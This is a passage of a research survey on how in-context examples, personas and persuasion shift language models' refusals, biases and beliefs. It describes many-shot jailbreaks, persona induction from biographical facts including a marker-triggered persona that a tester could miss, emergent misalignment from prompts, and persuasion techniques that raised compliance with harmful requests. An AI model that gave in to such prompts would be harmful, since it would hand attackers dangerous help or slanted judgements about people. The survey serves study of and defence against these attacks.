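|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14% | 2% | 1% |
| 100 | 37% | 14% | 4% |
| 400 | 61% | 37% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 82% | 37% |

At 25 examples the two kinds of training look almost equally good, so a small test wouldn't reveal the difference. At 10,000 examples, the model with the higher C gives the bad answer 82% of the time, which isn't much better than with no extra training.

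K would matter most if training could raise it. If K were 3, the probability could never exceed about 5%, however long the prompt. The threshold of 1 suits yes-or-no answers, but for a long reply −log P stays far above 1 even when the attack works, because any exact wording is unlikely.

### What training changed in Claude

Anil and colleagues measured how the curve changed during Anthropic's ordinary post-training, in which the model first imitates good replies and then receives rewards for producing them. Both stages raised the intercept and left the exponent about the same. A single harmful question became less likely to succeed, but each further example helped the attacker about as much as before.

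They then trained directly against the attack, either by having the model imitate harmless replies to many-shot prompts of up to ten examples or by using reinforcement learning on such prompts with a smaller Claude 2.0 model. The intercept again rose and the exponent hardly changed. Devoting up to half of the reinforcement-learning prompts to the attack made no real difference, and K didn't shift significantly either. The result resembles what Arora and colleagues found for instruction tuning in Llama 3.1 8B.

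Anil and colleagues acknowledge that a higher intercept may be enough when the context window is short. But they lowered the intercept again by combining the examples with another known jailbreak, which shortened the prompt they needed. A million-token window also holds about fourteen times as much text as their longest prompts, so with α at 0.5 a developer would have to multiply C by nearly four to offset the difference.

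### A flatter curve in a small model

Panickssery, one of the researchers on the original study, and Ackerman got a different result in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025). They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 prompts. Some were many-shot attacks that ended with a proper refusal or a polite answer, and the rest were ordinary conversations and a few number puzzles. They also tried input sanitisation, in which the company running the model removes any markers for the user's and assistant's turns that a user has pasted in, so an attacker has to make up other labels for the speakers.

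Training flattened the curve, and on the insult test its slope went from −0.013 to 0.001, where zero means that further examples have no effect. Two other models judged the replies to prompts with 48 examples. They rated 3% or 4% of the replies to the insult prompts appropriate before training and 97% to 100% afterwards. On one set of harmful requests, the share of appropriate replies rose from about 55% to 98%. Sanitisation alone stopped nearly all the attacks on three sets of harmful requests, but at least half of the replies on the insult test were still inappropriate.

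Ackerman and Panickssery think their training succeeded because half of the attacks in it used made-up speaker labels. When they trained a model without those labels, it didn't resist attacks that differed from its training set. Length may also have mattered, since their training prompts contained up to 49 harmful examples or 65 insults, while Anil and colleagues had stopped at ten.

The tests used at most 48 examples, so they never exceeded the lengths used in training. They also covered only one model, with 8 billion parameters, and prompts of at most 8,192 tokens. On one set of harmful requests the slope was flatter but still negative, and Ackerman and Panickssery project that the attack would begin to work again at around 256 examples, the number that had worked on Claude 2.0. The study therefore shows that training can change the exponent, at least over a short range, but not that the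 curve stays flat.

The trained model could still learn from its context. On a parity task, it had to work out the rule, without instructions, from strings of ones and zeros followed by strings of the words "evens" and "odds". It did as well as the original model with up to 64 examples. It also refused fewer harmless questions that sound harmful. In long harmless conversations, though, the judges preferred the original model's reply 52% to 59% of the time and the trained model's 18% to 23%, apparently because of its style.

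The parity result is only somewhat encouraging for users like the one at the hospital. Ackerman and Panickssery had put number puzzles into the training data to protect the skill it tests, and parity is a neutral rule, so a model has few prior expectations to overcome. A fairer test would be whether the trained model still follows a dozen examples that correct a stereotype. Ackerman and Panickssery also tried activation steering as a defence. Weak steering didn't stop the attacks, and steering strong enough to have an effect also disrupted ordinary use of the context.

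### Does the curve level off?

In the formula, a K well above zero would protect a model from prompts of any length. A 2024 workshop paper, *In-Context Learning, Can It Break Safety?*, reported a similar result. Harmful examples jailbroke two small chat models, Vicuna-7B and Starling-7B, but not the Llama models. The examples made harmful replies from the Llama models more likely, but the probability levelled off while the models were still safe, even with a very large number of examples.

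This seems to contradict Anil and colleagues, who got Llama 2 70B to give malevolent answers. But they tested that model with yes-or-no questions about personality, and saying "yes" to a nasty statement is a smaller step than writing dangerous instructions. The floor could easily differ between the two.

More recent results are mixed. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 32 to 256 harmful examples. The success rate on Llama-3.1-8B peaked at 63.5% with 64 examples, while on Qwen2.5-7B it kept rising, from 22.0% to 39.5%. The paper also gives 39.5% as Qwen's rate at 32 examples, so these figures need some care.

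The success rate can stay flat while a harmful reply becomes steadily more likely, if the change isn't yet large enough for a judge to count the model's reply as harmful. It can also level off because most of the questions that can draw a harmful reply already do. So neither a plateau nor a rise over a few hundred examples shows what would happen with many thousands.

### Defences placed in the prompt

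A company that runs a model can add text to a user's prompt without retraining the model. Anil and colleagues tried this against attacks with 205 examples asking for help with deception. Putting examples of refusals before the attack lowered its success rate only from 61% to 54%. Warning the model about jailbreaks before and after the attack lowered it from 61% to 2%. They didn't measure how the warnings would affect ordinary conversations.

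Position may explain much of the gap. Chen and colleagues added one example of a harmful question being refused to the prompts used in attacks on Llama-3.1-8B. Putting the example at the start of the prompt reduced the attacks' success rate from 63.5% to 58.0%, and putting it in the middle reduced the rate to 42.5%. When it came at the very end, after the attacker's question, the rate fell to 4.2%. The defence remained effective with 256 examples. The rate at which Llama refused harmless questions barely rose, from 9.0% to 9.2% on one test and from 8.0% to 8.4% on another.

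Chen and colleagues chose this defence after looking at the internal numbers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B as the models read a harmful question. As the number of preceding examples rose from 1 to 16, those numbers moved step by step from the region typical of harmful questions towards the one typical of harmless questions. They describe this movement as a temporary form of fine-tuning, which a single safe example can counteract. The practical result doesn't depend on their derivation, which is an approximation that holds only for small changes and doesn't by itself explain why one refusal should outweigh 256 harmful answers.

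A company controls what comes last in the prompt, so an attacker can't add more examples after the defence. But an example of a refusal only helps when refusing is the right response. The right response to the hostile user's next note about a person of the chosen nationality is a fair draft, and a model that refused to write it would be useless to an honest court reporter. The equivalent defence would be a fair example about the same group, but the company would have to know in advance which group or product the user had picked.

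### Mixing harmless and harmful examples

An attack that uses only bad examples is an extreme case. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, combined examples of an assistant answering harmful questions with examples of it answering ordinary ones. If a model learned only that the assistant complies with requests, both kinds should make it more likely to answer a harmful question. If the model already predicted that the assistant would answer ordinary questions, the ordinary examples should teach it nothing.

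They tested four open models with 1,404 harmful questions and up to 128 examples. None of the models treated the two kinds as interchangeable. Dai and Patel then kept the number of harmful examples fixed, added harmless ones, and fitted this equation to the results:

log-odds of a harmful answer = β₀ + β₁·log(N_h + 1) + β₂·log(N_b + 1)

N_h is the number of harmful examples and N_b is the number of harmless ones. β₂ was about −0.18 for Llama-3.1-8B and −0.20 for Google's Gemma 4 31B, so adding 32 harmless examples roughly halves the odds of a harmful answer. It was indistinguishable from zero for OLMo 3.1 32B. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, it was slightly positive, so the same 32 examples would raise the odds by about 12%, though the model rarely gave harmful answers.

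The halving may seem surprising, because the harmless examples were general requests, mostly unrelated to safety. Dai and Patel suggest that the two models treat them as evidence of a helpful and harmless assistant, which would refuse. Ordinary work in the same conversation might therefore weaken a planted association, at least in some models.

The order of the examples also mattered. With 32 of each kind, Gemma gave harmful answers about 35 percentage points more often when the harmful examples came last than when they came first. The difference was about 19 points for Llama and 13 for OLMo. Harmful examples in the middle of the prompt were no more effective than those at the start, so the effect depended on having some close to the final question. The belief-updating formula can't account for this because it has no term for order. An average over a long conversation could also miss the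 effect if a user saves the slanted examples for the end.

Dai and Patel also compared versions of OLMo from different stages of training. After the stage in which the model imitates good replies, 32 harmless examples raised the odds of a harmful answer by nearly 40%. At that point, general cooperation still seemed to carry over to harmful requests. After the next stage, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected replies, the effect was gone. The kind of training seems to matter, not just the amount, though the comparison covers only one family of models and can't show what changed inside it.

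A model can copy the style of example replies and still refuse a request. In another test, every example reply began with the same cheerful phrase of agreement. Llama copied the phrase in 51.5% of its refusals. Gemma copied it in 52.1% of the replies in which it complied, but in only 0.1% of its refusals. A developer who wants users to control style but not refusals might prefer Llama's pattern, although Llama was also easy to jailbreak.

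### How newer models fare

Many-shot prompts still work on some recent models. Gemma 4, released in 2026, gave more harmful answers as the share of harmful examples rose, and it was the most sensitive to the order of the examples among the four models Dai and Patel tested. GPT-OSS-20B, released in 2025 and smaller, stayed resistant with up to 128 examples. Dai and Patel suspect that OpenAI trained it against this kind of attack. In tests by Chen and colleagues, two larger models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, gave harmful answers to 10.7% and 12.1% of attacks with 256 examples. Both rates had risen with the number of examples, though they were well below those of the small Llama and Qwen models.

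For the newest commercial models, the evidence comes from broader tests of jailbreaks. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from real use and from people hired or invited to attack it, and refuses fewer harmless requests. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and the testers found no general jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. The testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the costs for the four models differed by more than a factor of a hundred.

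These results don't isolate the effect of many examples, and commercial products often have separate filters that catch dangerous requests regardless of what the model would do. A filter for weapons or hacking isn't designed to catch a slanted description of a nationality or a brand of kettle. Resistance also doesn't always carry over from one release to the next. The security company Adversa AI found that an attack using only a few examples succeeded 60% of the time on GPT-5.4 but never on the older GPT-5.

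## Examples that change judgements about people and values

Unfair judgements about a group are harder to measure than refusals. Many researchers use the Bias Benchmark for QA, a multiple-choice test that *BBQ* (2021) introduced. Each question describes two people from different groups, such as an old man and a young one, and asks which fits a stereotype, such as having a poor memory. The text of a clear question gives enough information to answer it, but the text of an ambiguous question doesn't, so the right answer is "unknown". The models of 2021 got at most 67.5% of the ambiguous questions right, and up to 77% of their errors fitted the stereotype.

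A common bias score for the ambiguous questions is

(1 − accuracy) × (2 × share of wrong answers that fit the stereotype − 1)

A model that names a person in 40% of its answers, and picks the stereotyped person in three out of four of those, scores 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The score can therefore rise because a model guesses more often, even if its preference between the two people stays the same. A model that always answers "unknown" scores zero, as does one that picks people at random.

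### Stereotyped and counter-stereotyped examples

*Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (2022) reports an early test of helpful and harmful uses of examples. Each prompt contained eight solved BBQ questions, and the researchers varied the kind of question and answer. Bias scores are percentages.

| Examples in the prompt | Ambiguous questions correct | Clear questions correct | Bias score (ambiguous) |
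|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5% | 43.2% | 3.7 |
| Ambiguous, stereotyped answers | 2.6% | 97.3% | 24.7 |
| Ambiguous, counter-stereotyped answers | 2.5% | 97.0% | 23.6 |
| Ambiguous, answered "unknown" | 99.9% | 13.2% | 0.0 |
| Balanced mixture | 96.8% | 76.0% | 2.4 |

The paper concludes that GPT-3 learned the bias in its examples. But the stereotyped and counter-stereotyped prompts had almost the same effect. With either, GPT-3 named a person nearly every time, and that person fitted the stereotype in a little over 60% of cases. A simpler explanation is that both prompts led GPT-3 always to name someone, and its prior determined whom. A well-meaning user who pasted in the counter-stereotyped examples would have made the answers worse.

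A written instruction worked better. When the researchers told GPT-3 to treat groups equally and to choose "unknown" if it lacked information, the bias score under the stereotyped prompt fell from 24.7 to 1.9. Accuracy on clear questions also fell, from 97.3% to 51.5%.

Later models rarely stereotype on this test when the question names the group. *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the names with cues. For example, a Muslim character became "Person A", who prays five times a day. The study kept only the 60 of 140 cues on which human annotators largely agreed. Eight open models had a mean bias score of 0.05 with named groups and 0.31 with cues. When the cue was irrelevant, such as owning a blue pen, the same models answered at least 93% of ambiguous questions correctly, so the social meaning of the cues caused the difference. Three commercial models, including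 Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5-mini, scored 0.10 or less.

An instruction to be fair lowered the open models' score from 0.31 to 0.13, and adding five solved examples lowered it to 0.06. The exception was caste, where the score fell from 0.60 to 0.23 on average and Llama-3.3-70B still scored 0.56.

Some of this improvement may come from the habit of answering "unknown" that GPT-3 acquired when every example had that answer. Accuracy on ambiguous questions rose from 27% to 89%, so the models answered "unknown" far more often. Vedula and colleagues exclude "unknown" answers from their accuracy score for clear questions, so we can't tell from that score whether the models also began to answer "unknown" when the text contained the answer.

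The gender shown in the examples mattered more in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026), which tested models that read images. After eight examples showing women, all six models became worse at predicting pronouns for men relative to women. After eight showing men, five of the six shifted the other way. So the hospital user's method can shift the gender a model assumes toward either men or women. Examples of one gender also raised errors on the other. However, predicting pronouns is different from judging a group to be criminal or untrustworthy.

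### Assigned roles and stray words

A user can also tell a model to speak as a particular character, or persona. Studies from 2023 and 2024 found that a persona could multiply the toxicity of ChatGPT's output, and that models that openly rejected stereotypes still made prejudiced reasoning errors when in character. However, a 2025 study found that agreeable and honest personas could reduce measured bias. Feng, Fang and Evans (2026) review this work in *The Illusion of Debiasing* and ask whether a kinder persona is also fairer.

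In one study, researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V3.2 short descriptions of personas that were high or low in one of six personality traits. None of the twelve personas reliably reduced stereotyping on the BBQ bias benchmark. The persona low in honesty and humility had the largest effect, raising Llama's average bias score to 54.5 out of 100. On questions about physical appearance and social class, the score reached 100, meaning that every answer was wrong and fitted the stereotype.

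In free writing, the personas changed the tone towards all groups at once. Feng and colleagues measured the gap in sentiment between groups, and it changed by more than chance in only a small minority of 144 comparisons. Some of those changes went in opposite directions. GPT-4o-mini's gap between racial groups narrowed by 0.11 with a high-agreeableness persona, while several other personas widened its gap between religious groups by about 0.1. If the hospital user asked only for a warmer writer, the notices might well become warmer but still call nurses "she".

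The descriptions were short, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that longer ones or worked examples might have a larger effect. Pairing personas may also help. In *Multi-Persona Thinking for Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026), a model considers a question from contrasting positions, such as a grandfather's and a grandson's. Llama-3.1-8B did better on the bias benchmark BBQ with this method than with rival methods.

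A single word can shift an answer. *Guilt by Association* (2026) put a sentence mentioning a concept associated with women or men before a question about a person's likely gender. Across nine models, female-associated concepts raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%, even though the person in the sentence did not actively engage with the concept. The hospital's notes presumably contain many words that a model links with women, and these could work against the corrective examples.

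Post-training can hide such associations without removing them. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared the pretrained and post-trained versions of Llama 3 70B. Post-training cut explicit agreement with stereotypes about Black people from 49.6% to 8.1%. But in a word-association task, it raised the share of answers linking "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons from 64.1% to 91.4%. With names that suggest race in place of the words "black" and "white", the post-trained model's share was only 38.5%. The researchers argue that the model reads the bare words as colours, so its training against racism doesn't affect the answer. Vedula and colleagues' results with cues are consistent with this. A safeguard that depends on a group's name could easily miss a prompt that only describes the group.

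Stereotypes can also build up without a hostile user. *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced* (2025) describes a simulated workplace where model agents started on neutral terms. Their interactions became stereotyped, and the effect grew over more rounds and when some agents had authority over others.

### Spread to unrelated questions

In all these tests, the question concerned the same kind of judgement as the prompt, but examples can also affect answers on other subjects. Researchers first saw this spread after fine-tuning, which is further training on a small, specialised dataset. Models fine-tuned on insecure code began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

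Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, got the same effect from prompts alone. They put bad examples from one narrow subject before harmless, unrelated questions and tested models from the Gemini, Kimi-K2, Grok and Qwen families. With 16 examples, between 1% and 24% of the answers were misaligned, depending on the model and the subject of the examples. Even two examples could produce some misaligned answers. Larger models were typically more susceptible, and having models reason before answering did not reliably prevent the effect.

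This seems to conflict with the finding of Anil and colleagues that discrimination examples did not make Claude 2.0 any more likely to help with deception. But Anil and colleagues asked for something the model had learned to refuse, so the examples had to overcome a strong tendency to refuse. Afonin and colleagues asked ordinary questions and counted harmful answers of any kind. Their measure was also broader than the goal of a hostile user, who wants a particular judgement about a particular group.

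### Harmless facts about one person

The examples need not be harmful. For *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, a forum post from early 2026, Berczi, Kim and colleagues filled prompts with questions and answers about everyday details of Adolf Hitler's life, such as his birthplace and taste in music. No single fact identified him. The researchers then asked Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 five questions about identity, such as the model's name, and five about values, such as its views on gender roles. They varied the number of facts and, for each number, asked every question 20 times, which gave 100 answers per set. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers.

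Llama identified as Hitler half the time after about six facts, and the rate followed the S-shaped curve that the belief-updating formula predicts. The judge scored its answers on values from 0 to 100 for alignment, and the score fell from about 92 to about 53 within ten facts, and to between 20 and 30 with 32 facts. GPT-4.1's score fell only to between 70 and 80.

The hundred answers cover only five questions. On a broader set of 38 questions, Llama's score fell from about 91 to 74, because the persona had relatively little effect on the answers to many of them. The scores also depend on one small judge model, which may have marked answers down for a dictator's tone as well as for their content.

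The researchers also made the persona conditional by putting markers around the biographical facts and mixing in unmarked answers from an ordinary assistant. Llama then answered as Hitler almost every time the new question had the markers, and stayed closer to its usual manner when it didn't. A tester who left out the markers would probably have missed the change.

The same method partly corrected a fine-tuned model. Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the facts until it adopted the persona, then put normal assistant answers in the prompt. These answers recovered 68% of the lost alignment when the model had been fine-tuned for two passes through the training data, but only 14% when it had been fine-tuned for five. Early on, a few such answers made the persona slightly more likely, perhaps because their layout resembled the training data.

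In a larger follow-up, Kim, Berczi and Ududec tested nine personas on thirteen models. The models crossed the halfway point within 3 to 10 facts. They fully adopted the identity of harmless personas with almost no misalignment, while harmful personas led them to give misaligned answers to up to 80% of unrelated questions. Content filters flagged 3% of the prompts, compared with 24% to 33% for a direct instruction to the same effect.

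Some models barely respond. *Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested four personas, including the villain Voldemort and Marie Curie, on a panel of 30 items. Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly changed when given biographical facts. Even with a direct system prompt, it scored 0.35 on a scale of how fully a model adopts a persona, against 0.96 for Llama-3.3-70B. It rarely refused the identity questions and mostly kept answering as an assistant. Most of these measurements rest on eight samples each, and the judge, GPT-4.1, was also one of the models tested. A second judge supported the main results, but the wording of the questions mattered a great deal. One measure of in-character reasoning fell from 0.94 to 0.55 when the researchers replaced leading questions with open ones.

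### Persona, pattern or guess

One explanation for these results is that a model infers who would have written the text in its context and answers as that person. If so, the examples should change answers to questions on topics they don't cover, and how the answers change should depend on whom the examples describe. Kim and colleagues found both. Examples that don't point to anyone in particular should have little effect, and in the original experiment, lists of German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names had essentially none, even with 90 examples.

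*I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* offers a test of this account. The researchers gave models nonsensical yes-or-no questions with answers, changing only the answers between personas. The models inferred the persona from the answers and acted on it when asked about safety. The nonsense was unrelated in meaning to the safety questions, so the prompt contained no harmful behaviour to copy.

A simpler explanation is that models continue whatever pattern they find in the examples. If so, the prompt would have to contain the behaviour itself, and the effect should be strongest on similar requests. GPT-3's results on BBQ fit this explanation well, because the format led it to always name someone. Anil and colleagues' discrimination examples also fit, because their effect did not transfer to deception. Kim and colleagues' results are hard to explain this way, because a list of biographical details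 doesn't show how to answer a question about ruling the world.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used models' internal numbers to measure how far each of 2,000 ordinary prompts lay from a set of insecure code. After fine-tuning on that code, four models gave less harmful answers to prompts further from it, with an average correlation of −0.75. When the models instead read eight harmful answers to open-ended questions, they tended to give more harmful answers to prompts further from the code. The average correlation was +0.43, and individual models ranged from about zero to +0.77. If the models were continuing a pattern from the examples in the prompt, harmfulness should roughly fade with distance, so this result counts against that explanation. The evidence is weak, though, because Li and colleagues measured distance from the code, and the eight examples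 had nothing to do with code.

Models may also treat the examples as a hint about what the user wants. If so, a clear instruction should change the result, and a model should be able to say something in character while still representing it internally as false. Afonin and colleagues found that instructions did change the result. Telling the model to put safety first lowered the rate of misaligned answers, and telling it to put the context first raised the rate. They see the effect as a conflict between safety training and the tendency to follow context.

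When a reader tried to repeat the Hitler experiment with a different prompt layout, Llama replied that the user seemed to be piecing together someone's profile. The researchers answered that they had seen this too, and that persona induction through examples is "largely role-play". In their later tests, GPT-4.1 called itself Voldemort after reading biographical facts but refused to explain how a leader could silence critical journalists, whereas it gave advice when a system prompt told it to be Voldemort.

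In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal numbers, to separate true statements from false ones. They then induced 15 historical personas in Llama 3.3 70B and used the probe to score false claims that each figure would have accepted, such as the belief among Darwin's contemporaries that an ether carries light. After 32 biographical facts, these claims scored a little closer to true than other false claims about the same topics, but they stayed near the false end.

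Fine-tuning on insecure code or bad medical advice had a stronger effect than giving the model a persona. On a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, fine-tuning Llama on harmful data moved false claims about historical atrocities up by 0.28. When challenged, the model defended false claims 56% of the time. Fine-tuning it to play a historical figure moved that figure's false beliefs up by only 0.05, and the model defended them 14% of the time. Personas induced by text alone had even weaker effects.

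For prompts, the evidence favours a mixture of persona and guess, in which the model infers a character from the text and plays it because that seems to be the task. If so, a company could weaken the effect by stating the task clearly, much as the fairness instruction did for GPT-3. This would help less against a hostile user, whose task is already clear and looks ordinary. Readers of the next notice would see a person described as a criminal, even if the model still represented the claim internally as false.

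## Persuasion, debate and long reading

The hostile user could also use arguments instead of the twelve drafts. They might cite crime figures, quote a police chief or describe a victim's grief before asking for the next draft. The model would then have no example of a slanted draft to follow. It would have to accept the user's judgement and apply it, and it might do neither. The belief-updating formula doesn't help much here because it is based on the number of similar examples, while the force of an argument depends on its content and how reliable its source seems.

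Users can also change a model's answers with good arguments. The hospital user could explain why "she" is a poor default for a particular nurse, and the model should then change its drafts. A persuasion attack uses arguments or appeals to move a model to a false or harmful position. Researchers can't distinguish such an attack from a fair correction if they only count changed answers.

### Classic influence techniques

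Early research treated persuasion mainly as a jailbreak. In 2024, Zeng and colleagues published a taxonomy of forty techniques from social science and found that harmful requests reworded with them got past models' safety training more often. *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in Large Language Model Instructions* (2026) groups techniques from several such lists. Many rely on social obligations, such as returning a favour, keeping a commitment or going along with what others think. Others create distress or urgency, or appeal to the reader's wish to be good.

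Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, tested seven principles of persuasion on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning turned on. They asked the models for help making regulated substances and compared each persuasive prompt with a control of similar length and tone. Across 126,000 conversations, persuasion raised average compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. In their earlier study of GPT-4o mini, which doesn't reason before answering, compliance rose from 33.4% to 72.1%.

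Commitment had the largest effect, raising compliance from 47% to 83%. In those conversations, the model had already answered a milder request of the same kind. That answer is also an example of compliance, so the increase may come as much from in-context learning as from any pressure to be consistent. Appeals to a shared identity contain no such example but still raised compliance from 23% to 45%. Flattery raised it only from 19% to 26%, and the models sometimes remarked on the flattery in their reasoning.

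A hostile user may want a slanted judgement rather than dangerous instructions. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 60 questions, each asking for a negative verdict on one of a class of real institutions. The door-in-the-face technique starts with an excessive request, gets a refusal and then asks for less. Here the excessive request was to rank every institution in the class and declare the ranking objectively correct. Claude Opus 5 answered the smaller question 29.3% of the time when asked directly and 65.8% of the time after refusing the excessive request. The rate fell for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 24.7% to 1.7%, and for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 58.8% to 43.3%.

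The technique didn't work on refusals from public benchmarks, which mostly involved usable content such as instructions or code. Opus 5 became 13.3 points less likely to comply with those requests. But when Jordan rewrote 265 refused requests to ask for an explanation of the same topic, the models answered 263 of them every time. The models seem more reluctant to provide usable content than opinions. However, they chose which institution to name, so the test measures how willing they are to condemn one, not whether a user can choose which one they condemn.

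### Ask, persuade, ask again

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared deliberate persuasion with ordinary reading. They asked a model a question, had it complete a task that filled its context with text, then asked the question again.

The study measured the model's position in three ways: its choice between two opposing statements, called its stated belief; a rating from 0 to 100; and its behaviour, such as which tool it picked when every option implied a stance. For example, a model that supports veganism might book a vegan restaurant. GPT-5-mini judged which position each action reflected.

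Two of the tasks involved deliberate persuasion. In the debates, two models took opposite sides and argued however they liked. In the persuasion task, one model spent ten rounds trying to change the other's mind with an assigned technique, such as giving information, appealing to values or citing the views of respected people. The questions were 30 safety requests, chosen because one model accepted them and another refused, and 30 moral dilemmas based on principles from Michael Sandel's book *Justice*. The researchers ran each question three times for every pair of models.

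The other two tasks had no persuader. The models either read long political texts, up to 80,000 words each, or researched a topic on the web and took notes. Half of the 14 topics leaned conservative and half progressive. The models answered 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control and abortion before and after the reading or research.

The table gives the percentage of answers that changed. The persuasion columns cover only the information technique, and a dash means the researchers didn't test that model.

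| Model | Debate: stated belief | Debate: behaviour | Persuasion: stated belief | Persuasion: behaviour | Reading: stated belief | Reading: behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 72.7 | 43.3 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 40.0 | 27.2 | 37.8 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 24.4 | 19.4 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 37.8 | 25.0 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
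| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | – | – | 13.0 | 25.6 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | – | – | 27.2 | 23.3 |

GPT-5 changed its answers most under deliberate persuasion, while Grok 4 changed most after reading. Web research had less effect on stated beliefs and changed 1.7% to 10.8% of answers. The research tool mostly kept short excerpts and summaries, so the models never read a book's length of text from one point of view.

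In the persuasion task, GPT-5 and Claude changed their stated beliefs mostly in the early rounds, but their tool choices kept changing as the conversation went on. In the reading task, which compared 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens, longer conservative texts generally changed more answers. Progressive texts changed answers early or hardly at all, probably because the models already leaned progressive.

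Adding context doesn't always increase bias. In *AMEL* (2026), models judged a new item after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts in the same conversation, 90% of which were the same. The bias from those verdicts stayed roughly constant as the conversation grew. The two results don't conflict, because a list of yes-or-no verdicts carries much less information than a book.

### What a changed answer means

Half of the questions behind GPT-5's 72.7% figure were safety requests on which two models had already disagreed, so the figure doesn't show how often GPT-5 would change its answer to an ordinary question. Which technique looks strongest also depends on the measure. The information technique changed more of GPT-5's answers than debate did (72.7% compared with 54.7%), but the two moved its 0-to-100 ratings almost equally far from its original position, by 29.4 and 29.2 points. Appeals to values moved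 the ratings further, by 35.6 points, but changed fewer answers than information did.

Claude's lower figures may reflect firm safety training more than a general resistance to argument. Geng and colleagues report that Claude often refused to discuss the safety requests and tended to persuade the other model that they were harmful. The paper combines safety requests and moral dilemmas in one figure, so it's hard to tell which explanation is right.

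The direction of the changes after reading matters as much as their number. Claude changed 18.4% of its stated beliefs, but its share of conservative answers rose by only 4.5 points after conservative texts and fell by 4.5 after progressive ones. Grok changed 27.2% of its answers, but its share moved by 2.2 and 15.2 points respectively. Many of the changes must have cancelled each other out, and some may have occurred only because a model can answer the same question differently when asked twice.

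To find out which parts of a text mattered, the researchers also removed the sentences most relevant to each survey question, and the answers still changed. They conclude that a text's general framing matters more than its specific information. Their results for Grok with conservative texts support a weaker conclusion, because either part seems to have been enough to change its answers. The answers changed in 83% to 90% of cases when the relevant sentences were removed, and in 77% to 90% of cases when Grok read only those sentences. This test used ten survey questions and three conservative texts, so a single changed answer moves the rate by more than three percentage points.

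Some of the movement may also have been reasonable. A model given ten rounds of relevant facts perhaps ought to reconsider, and moral dilemmas have no answer key. Where there is a known answer, standing firm can be a fault. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) gave models up to 16 pieces of real evidence about scientific hypotheses. The evidence multiplied the odds that Qwen3 gave to the true outcome by about 2.7, but those of Claude Opus 5 by only about 1.4, the smallest factor of any model. Opus may have been rightly cautious about weak evidence, or it may have learned too little from it, and either would raise its score on a test of resistance to persuasion.

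The models' stated beliefs also predicted their behaviour poorly. After debate, GPT-5 changed its statements more often than its behaviour, while Claude did the opposite. The technique used significantly affected what the two models stated but not what they did. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) found a similar gap in GPT-4.1-nano, a small model that did web research after another model had tried to change its opinion. On most measures, it worked in much the same way whether or not it had been persuaded. A model might therefore concede the hostile user's point about a nationality and still write fair drafts, or refuse to concede it and write drafts that gradually become less fair.

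### Which models hold out, and on what

Researchers can measure how often persuasion makes a model wrong by using questions with known answers. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) used questions about general facts, medical research findings and whether a post is hateful. They had GPT-4o write arguments for the wrong answer, using repetition, logic, credibility or emotion, and gave the tested model up to four rounds of them. After each round, they asked the original question separately and read the answer from the model's next-token probabilities, so a model that rejected an argument but changed its answer would still count as persuaded.

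They define robustness as 100 minus the percentage of questions on which a right answer became wrong within four rounds.

| Model | General facts | Medicine | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0 | 42.9 | 88.2 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 57.9 | 28.8 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 60.7 | 17.2 | 19.6 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 45.3 | 12.7 | 7.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.9 | 4.7 | 45.5 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 4.3 | 1.5 | 4.7 |

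Greater size did not protect models from persuasion, and the larger Qwen model was far easier than the smaller one to argue out of its judgements about hate speech. Every model except Llama 3.3-70B was easiest to persuade on medicine, which fits the earlier prediction that weak priors are the easiest to overturn. The answers that later changed had started with lower self-reported confidence.

Two features of the design may make some models look harder to mislead than they are. The researchers kept only questions that GPT-4o answered with at least 95% confidence, and the closely related GPT-4o-mini probably had strong priors on the same questions. The score also treats a model as never misled on any question it got wrong from the start.

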